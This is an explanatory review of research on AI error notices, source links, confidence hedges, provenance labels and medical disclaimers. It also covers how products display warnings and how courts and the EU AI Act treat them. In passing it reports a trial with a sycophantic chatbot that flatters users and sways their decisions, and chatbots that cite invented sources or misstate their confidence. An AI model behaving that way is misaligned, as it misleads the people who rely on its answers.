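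Matched wording did not help people get more questions right. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Perhaps, like Spearing and colleagues' readers, they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't have a better one. Matched wording would probably be more useful to people who can look up the answers they doubt.

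The method also depends on a good measure of confidence, and a model's own rating may not be one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported about 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were. Newer models may do better, but a company would still need to test their ratings before adding hedges, because a confident tone on a wrong answer could be worse than a neutral one.

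### Source links and contradictions

Links let users check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports the most informative experiment on them, because the researchers tested links and explanations separately, on both right and wrong answers. They gave 308 Americans eight obscure yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. People could open the links but had agreed not to search elsewhere.

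The first two columns of the table come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), and the rest follow from them.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct decisions if 90% of answers are right | Correct decisions if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 63% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 72% | 48% |
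| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 69% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 74% | 52% |

(The first two d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.)

Links led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, whereas an explanation alone made them accept more of both. Links without an explanation were best for an unreliable system. But if a system is right nine times out of ten, links with an explanation would work better, because the explanation leads people to accept more of its many right answers.

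All the links in the experiment were real and relevant, and most of the linked pages were accurate. But chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support what they say. Such links could do harm, because some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, while 45 did so every time they could.

Contradictions within an explanation were another useful sign of error. For example, the wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in the answers to only three questions, so the questions may explain part of the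 difference. People still accepted most of the contradictory answers, although they could have noticed the problem from the text alone.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

A company can also tell users which kinds of answer its system tends to get wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, one had help from an AI with a stated accuracy of 90%, and one had the same AI plus descriptions of its weaknesses. The descriptions appeared on 10 of the 30 items. These items belonged to two types that the AI often got wrong, and each description stated the AI's accuracy on that type.

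The descriptions improved people's accuracy in two ways. They helped people correct the AI's errors on items it was more likely to get wrong, and they led people to rely more on the AI for items without a description, where it was more accurate. But a description adds little when an error is already obvious, and it doesn't help someone who can't work out the right answer. With only 25 people in each group for each task, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

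These descriptions narrow down what to doubt, as a warning should, and unlike a hedge they don't require the system to judge its own answers. But the company has to find stable patterns of error, which is easier for an image classifier with a fixed set of categories than for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject and changes with each new model. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore messages that appear all the time.

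The simplest description of a system is its overall accuracy. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues let people make decisions themselves, such as whether a hotel review was deceptive, or hand them to one of ten AI systems, some much worse than others. Accuracy figures helped people avoid the bad systems, but people also underused the good ones. Even with full information about quality, they handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and ended up about 20% worse off than if they had handed over all of them. An accurate notice that a system is wrong one time in ten may therefore lead people to rely on themselves and do worse.

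### What checking costs

An invented example shows why it matters where a warning directs people's attention. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and each check takes three minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. A general notice gives users no reason to check one answer rather than another. Users who take it literally check every answer, which takes 300 minutes and finds all 10 errors, while those who ignore it spend no time and find none.

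Now suppose the chatbot flags 20 of the answers as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 errors. Checking those 20 answers takes 60 minutes and leaves 2 errors undetected. The table also shows three worse sets of flags.

| What the user checks | Minutes | Errors found | Errors missed | Minutes per error found | Errors among unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 300 | 10 | 0 | 30 | – |
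| No answers | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 flagged answers, good flag | 60 | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5% |
| 20 flagged answers, mediocre flag | 60 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 6.3% |
| 5 flagged answers, overconfident model | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7.4% |
| 20 flagged answers, flags unrelated to errors | 60 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 10% |

The mediocre flag would still be well worth having. It is about as good as a flag based on the internal confidence of the models Steyvers and colleagues tested, if that confidence follows the usual bell-shaped curves.

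Poor calibration can eliminate the gain even when a model ranks its answers fairly well. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, for example, it is right about 70% of the time. Suppose the company flags every answer with confidence below 70%. If the model overstates its confidence, only 5 answers might be flagged, and 7 errors would reach users unflagged. If it understates its confidence, 60 answers might be flagged, and checking them would take three hours. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, checking the flagged answers is no better than checking answers at random.

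Flags can also lead users to trust the unflagged answers too much. With the good flag, only 2 of the 80 unflagged answers are wrong, so users can reasonably trust them more than before. With the useless flag, 8 of the 80 are wrong, the same rate as before, but users may trust them more anyway. Cabrera and colleagues' participants relied more on the AI when an item had no description, which was justified only because the descriptions were accurate.

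Suppose users normally notice 3 in 10 errors by reading attentively, but only 1 in 10 when they assume that unflagged answers are safe. Without flags, they find 3 errors. With the useless flag, they find 2 by checking and on average 0.8 by reading, or 2.8 in total. They have spent an hour and found slightly fewer errors than they would have without flags.

Even the good flag has a drawback if people reject flagged answers instead of checking them. A user who discards all 20 flagged answers avoids 8 errors but loses 12 correct answers.

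People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when verifying an answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. A link to the exact passage that supports a claim might therefore help more than a more strongly worded warning, because it could shorten a check from three minutes to a few seconds.

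### Making people think before they accept an answer

Designers can build in a step that interrupts people, instead of giving them information and hoping they use it. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that they come from medicine and aviation, where doctors may have to consider another diagnosis before settling on one, and pilots go through checklists.

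In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied cognitive forcing, which adds steps that prompt people to think for themselves, to AI advice about nutrition decisions. One such step is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. These steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best.

Later results have been less consistent. According to *AI Watchdog*, three such steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who were assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. In another experiment, people were less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers when shown part of its solution than when shown no explanation, and least likely when shown the whole solution.

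Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer helps people who already know something about the subject. A doctor can form a view of a patient before consulting an AI system, and will then notice if the AI's answer differs. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine would have to guess, and a guess that differs from the AI's answer is poor evidence that the AI is wrong.

Committing to an answer could also make people reject good advice. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students chose a diagnosis before they saw ChatGPT's and rarely changed it. Their reluctance may have done no harm in the study's ambiguous cases, but it would if the AI were usually right.

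A compulsory step also applies to both right and wrong answers. If it took one minute per answer, the user in the invented example would spend 100 minutes on it, 90 of them on right answers. Requiring it only for flagged answers would take 20 minutes, but its value would then depend on how accurate the flags are.

### Doubt, checking and finding the error

All these designs are supposed to make people doubt an answer, check it, and find the error. Recent experiments show that one of these steps often fails to lead to the next.

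Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave each person three right and three wrong answers. People could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of what the chatbot told them, and others never checked. Whether someone checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

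If people normally behave this way, their checking does not depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong. People who always check spend most of their effort on correct answers, while those who never check accept every wrong answer that sounds plausible. A general notice could persuade a few people who never check to always check, but it would not help either group decide which answers to check.

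Checking also did not always make people more accurate. Those who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. The researchers did not assign people to these sources, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways. But Yazan and colleagues describe five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

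In the experiment on source links, people opened at least one link for roughly 25 of every 100 wrong answers that came with links. They then gave the right answer for only about 9 of those 25, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate. People who opened a link spent about two minutes on the question, twice as long as those who did not, so many of them probably made a real effort. Someone who opens a source and misses that it contradicts the answer may be worse off than someone who never looked, because they now think they have verified the answer.

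An explanation can also satisfy people without helping them find an error. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve, along with an AI's solutions, half of which were wrong. People judged whether each solution was right and earned more for correct judgments. One group saw only the solution, and others also saw some kind of explanation.

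When people saw the solution alone, they accepted 61% of right solutions and 53% of wrong ones. An explanation that argued only that the solution was right raised both rates, to 75% and about 58%. An explanation that gave arguments for and against raised acceptance of right solutions to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to about 47%. A summary of the AI's reasoning also did both, but only slightly (65% and 52%).

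Palod and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that the balanced explanation was the only kind that really improved people's judgment. By d′, the one-sided explanation (0.46) did almost as well as the balanced one (0.54), and both did better than no explanation (0.19). People who saw no explanation also had the highest rate of false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. With 25 people in each group, any of these differences could be due to chance. Having a chatbot argue against its own answer is still worth testing on a larger scale, because it gives people some of the counterarguments that a bare warning lacks.

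### Labels that identify content as AI-made

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested whether people judge accuracy by provenance labels, some of which the law now requires. They had 433 people in China read eight short health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, basing four on accurate articles and four on rumours that experts had debunked. Each post appeared either without a label or with a red one that read "the content was detected as being generated by AI". People rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

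The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71 points according to the published estimates. Without labels, people rated accurate posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With labels, they no longer rated accurate posts as more credible, and false posts scored slightly higher, though not significantly so.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of AI as objective but cold. If so, the label might make a false claim presented as fact seem more reliable and a careful explanation seem less reliable. Alternatively, the label may have made people less sure of their own judgment, so that they gave ratings nearer the middle of the scale. That would lower the scores of accurate posts and raise those of false ones, which the researchers had chosen partly because people in a pilot study found them hard to believe.

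The rise in credibility for false posts needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it comes from only four posts on two topics. Lin and Zhang note that earlier studies have mostly found that AI labels lower people's ratings of a text, and they think favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain the difference. The loss of credibility for accurate posts fits the earlier research better, and it was larger among people with more negative views of AI.

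The researchers had also told everyone at the start that some of the posts would be incorrect. This was in effect a general warning, but it did not stop people from misreading the label.

The effect of a label may also depend on what it is attached to. In *See, trust, and interact* (2026), Chen, Lai and colleagues asked 60 Chinese high-school students to view replies by social media bots and news posts with AI-generated images. A simple label increased the students' trust in the bots but reduced their trust in the news posts. With about 20 students in each group, these results are only suggestive. They are another reason not to use a provenance label in place of an error notice, since readers may take the same words as a recommendation in one place and a warning in another.

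## What deployed notices look like, who sees them, and what the law asks of them

In the experiments, researchers usually put notices where people could hardly miss them, while AI companies tend to put theirs in small type at the bottom of the screen. The table shows the notices in four widely used products, as described in Windows Latest (2025), BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* and Popular Science's *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*.

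| Product | Notice | Position | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | At the bottom of the answers | Windows Latest, November 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | "AI-generated content may be incorrect" | Below the box where users type | Windows Latest, November 2025 |
| Gemini | "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" | In a footnote that stays on the screen | BGR |
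| Google AI Overviews | "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" | In fine print with the summary | Popular Science, 2026 |

All four are general warnings, and three also tell users to check.

The companies are more specific on their help pages. Google writes in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries above its search results "can and will make mistakes". It suggests opening the links, trying other searches and asking the question in several ways. Anthropic explains in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* that its chatbot Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis. Microsoft (2026), in a note dated August 18, adds that Copilot can misrepresent a web page even when the page is reliable. These warnings are closer to the kind that worked best with eyewitnesses, but users have to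 go looking for them.

Some people who rely on AI output may never see a notice. Microsoft promotes Copilot's voice mode as hands-free, so a person using it may not be looking at a screen. Someone who receives an email that Copilot drafted sees only the email.

### Changes to the notices

Companies change these notices often. In April 2025, Google showed a small "Check important info" notice under its AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). By November it was testing a much larger version that advised people to check information in multiple places and had a "Learn more" button.

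On October 31, 2025, by contrast, Microsoft (2025) told administrators of its office software that the notice in Copilot Chat would be off by default. The company explained that some users had found it too distracting and others too subtle. On December 1, Microsoft reversed the plan, keeping the notice on and letting administrators make it bold and link it to their organisation's own AI policy. Asböck, in *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat*, tested the new setting. According to its description, the notice would still disappear if administrators left the setting alone, but it remained several days later.

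Complaints that the notice is distracting are weak evidence that some users still see it, but Microsoft did not publish how many complained.

### A ready-made notice

Many smaller companies use a notice that someone else wrote. Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, has a guideline called *Disclaimer* for developers who build with its design components. A developer who adds the disclaimer component gets this text by default: "AI can make mistakes. Verify important information and double check responses." One setting inserts the name of the AI system, and another replaces the text.

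The guidance on placement is sensible. Developers should put the disclaimer at the bottom of the content it applies to, close enough for users to connect the two, and not in a footer for the whole page. They should also leave it out if there is no real limitation. But the default text is the same whether the system is summarising a letter or estimating the cost of a claim. Developers could replace it with a description of the errors their system actually makes, but they would have to test the system first, which the default text doesn't require.

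In *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, Microsoft uses Gemini's notice as an example of a technique that may reduce overreliance, but warns that such techniques can backfire and says companies should test them with actual users.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

A warning can also be part of the answer, as when a chatbot's reply includes a statement that it is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, covering symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to models released from 2022 onwards.

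A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. On the medical questions, the average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

These averages make the trend look smoother than it is. The figure for 2022 comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the figure for 2025 from four, two of which never gave a disclaimer. Most of the 2024 average came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. But rates also fell within companies. Google's next Flash model had a rate of 2.1%, and OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% to 16.5% with GPT-4 and to zero with GPT-4.5.

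Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure looks wrong. They also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. The rates they list for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Disclaimers for images declined too, but apparently by much less than the published figure implies.

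Disclaimers were also rare where a mistake could easily do harm. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of mental health answers and 0.3% of answers about medicines. The models did somewhat better with images, giving more disclaimers when the image showed something serious.

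These results don't show what patients saw. Sharma and colleagues reached the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results exclude the standing notices on the companies' websites. They also tested all the models in 2025, so the figure for 2022 describes how an old model responded in 2025, not what its users read in 2022. The newest models in the study are now well over a year old, so the "about 1%" figure describes early 2025.

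It is also unclear whether patients lost much protection. Among the models that read images, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). An answer that tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance may also protect them better than one that opens with "I am not a doctor", but by the study's definition only the second contains a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer is the more promising part of this advice, since a disclaimer on every answer would be another general notice.

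### Health warnings in Google's AI Overviews

For some health searches, Google's warning came only after the advice. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a Guardian report from February 2026, the first summary people saw when they searched for medical information had no disclaimer. They had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer text, where smaller, lighter type advised them to consult a professional and added that "AI responses may include mistakes".

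People who stopped at the summary therefore got no warning, and the rest got it after reading everything. Sonali Sharma, who led the study of medical disclaimers, told the Guardian that a complete-looking answer at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from scrolling. If she is right, most people who reach the disclaimer were already reading carefully.

Google did not dispute the placement, but replied that the summaries often include advice to seek medical attention when appropriate. This is a reasonable point, because such advice is specific to the question and appears where people are reading. How well it makes up for the missing disclaimer depends on how often it appears when a summary is wrong, and Google gave no figures.

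### Whether people still notice

Even a well-placed notice may stop working because of habituation, which means people respond less to something as they see it repeatedly. The best evidence comes from computer-security warnings, such as those browsers show before opening a suspicious website. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further after that. It dropped less when the warnings changed in appearance.

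Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, found that people's attention to warnings declined over five working days but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones became less likely to heed warnings about what the apps could access. People whose warnings kept changing in appearance remained much more careful.

Most of these warnings interrupted people and required a response. AI error notices do neither, so they are probably easier to ignore from the start. In the experiment reported in *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008), 79% of people heeded warnings that blocked a fraudulent website until they made a choice, while only one person heeded a passive warning that left the site usable.

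The nearest eye-tracking research on AI concerns provenance labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at faces, some of them incorrectly labeled. It concluded that a label can affect how people process an image before they have fully evaluated it. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) applies eye tracking to disclosures on news articles. People in such experiments see a label in a laboratory, often for the first time. Neither experiment measured whether long-time ChatGPT users still look at the notice under the answer.

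Todkar claims that people show "banner blindness" to AI disclaimers, but inferred this from their ratings of how much a banner had influenced them, without recording where they looked. Participants may have read the banner and decided that it changed nothing.

A larger trial suggests that people do read a banner that is new to them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and takes their side. Three groups had a banner above the chat throughout. The basic banner disclosed only that they were talking to an AI, and it didn't significantly change what people thought of the system. The other two banners described the sycophancy, and one of them also described its possible effects. People who saw these two found the chatbot less objective, so at least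 some must have read them. But the banners had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. If people can read a more specific notice, believe it and still follow the advice, then notices can't be weak only because people overlook them.

Users may also learn from experience that the notice seldom matters. Someone who has checked twenty answers and found them all correct has a reason to check less, and changing the notice's appearance would not remove that reason. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, quote a user who checked the results at first but became "more trusting" over time. Other users said that checking was an extra step that defeated the purpose of using AI.

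Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council, a producer of public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Most people, then, learn nothing new from a notice that AI "can make mistakes". Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes. They probably check less than they say, since people tend to describe their habits favourably. In the experiment on source links, most people never opened one.

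About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This works only for errors that people can spot.

The survey also asked people to highlight phrases they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. In one notice, about four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for each one who marked it as unhelpful. The ratio for "AI can make mistakes" was only about 1.5. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell people clearly how to check. They also suggest telling users that AI is constantly improving, because respondents liked this. But people can like a sentence that makes them less careful, and the survey did not test how any of the phrases affected behaviour. Some respondents asked for information that would have been more useful than either of the quoted phrases, such as how often AI is wrong and on which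 subjects.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of disclosure, but not error notices. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell those people.

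Under the same article, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The disclosure must be clear and reach people no later than their first contact with the system or content.

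Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 50 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output. The proposal did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

Blanchard and colleagues group Article 50 with disclaimers because both inform the user without changing the answer. But they give different information. A company could comply with the chatbot rule by writing "You are chatting with an AI" without mentioning mistakes, which would be close to the basic banner in the sycophancy trial.

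The Act comes closer to requiring error notices in its rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and credit scoring. Companies that make these systems must state how accurate the systems are and what could make them less accurate. However, the companies give this information to the employer or bank that uses the system, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it an important question.

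### How courts have treated warnings

Courts have disagreed about how much a company can rely on a warning. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, passengers could claim the reduction after booking. The airline's policy page ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to compensate Moffatt.

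Blanchard and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision was not based on an error notice, so it doesn't settle how much one would have helped. But the reasoning is awkward for a company that tells customers to check its chatbot's answers, since they would usually check them with the company itself.

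Warnings about errors helped OpenAI defend itself in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it gave him a false summary that said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the summary as fact. The court also based its ruling on findings that the journalist did not believe the claim and never published it, that Walters had suffered no damage, and that he had not shown OpenAI was at fault, so OpenAI might have won without the warnings.

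A German court ruled the other way a year later. Google's AI Overviews had linked two Munich publishing companies to scams, apparently because the system confused them with other firms. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* reports that the false claims appeared for certain searches that included words such as "scam". On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading them. According to The Decoder (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, not just a list of what others had written. ASIS International reports that the court also found that a disclaimer telling users to verify the information did not protect Google from liability. The order is temporary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

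| Case | Who was harmed or complained | What happened to the warning or "check elsewhere" argument |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | A customer who relied on the answer | The tribunal rejected it |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, 2025 | A man the answer falsely described | The court gave the warnings weight |
| Munich ruling on AI Overviews, 2026 | Two companies the answers falsely described | The court found the disclaimer insufficient |

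The judges were applying different laws to different facts, so the different outcomes don't necessarily mean that they disagreed about how well warnings work. One journalist saw the claim about Walters and disbelieved it, while Google was showing its summaries to anyone who made the relevant searches.

### Legal protection without a change in behaviour

A notice can help a company in court even if it has no effect on users. In the Georgia case, the court asked how a reasonable reader would understand the answer. A lawyer can argue this point from the wording on the screen, without showing that the actual reader noticed it. The company can also use the notice as evidence that it took some care. To find out whether a notice protects people, researchers need a different measure, such as how many wrong answers people accepted.

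A notice can also shift blame to the user, even when it doesn't prevent the user's mistake. Willison reports that after an American lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, many people argued that he should have read the warning on every page of the site. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have punished lawyers for such filings because checking sources is part of a lawyer's job.

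Conversely, suppose a more prominent notice led half of all readers to check a false claim about a company. That would be a large success by the standards of the experiments, but the other half would still believe the claim, and the company would still have grounds to complain. Google tells Gemini users that the chatbot's responses "should not be attributed to Google" (Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*), but the Munich court attributed the AI Overviews to Google.

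### What observation can show about effects

Anyone can observe a notice's wording, where it appears and when it changes, but observing its effect is much harder. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database of 1,434 legal cases involving AI-invented material as of May 2026. These cases show that general warnings don't always prevent serious mistakes. But nobody counts the lawyers who checked and removed a reference after seeing a notice, so we can't tell from the total how often notices fail.

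Comparing AI users with non-users doesn't show whether the notices work. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, people who used AI were no more likely than others to say that it often makes mistakes, although they had presumably seen far more notices. People may learn nothing from the notices, or those who distrust AI may avoid it, which would hide any effect the notices have on the people who keep using it.

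Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Medical disclaimers became rarer while models became more accurate, so harm could have fallen even if the disclaimers had been useful. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

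The companies are in a much better position to measure whether a notice works. When Google tested a larger notice in November 2025, it could have shown the notice to a random half of users and compared how often each half opened the links, searched again or returned to correct a mistake. Combining these records with a sample of answers that experts had already marked as right or wrong would show whether the larger notice led people to check more, and whether they checked the answers that needed it.
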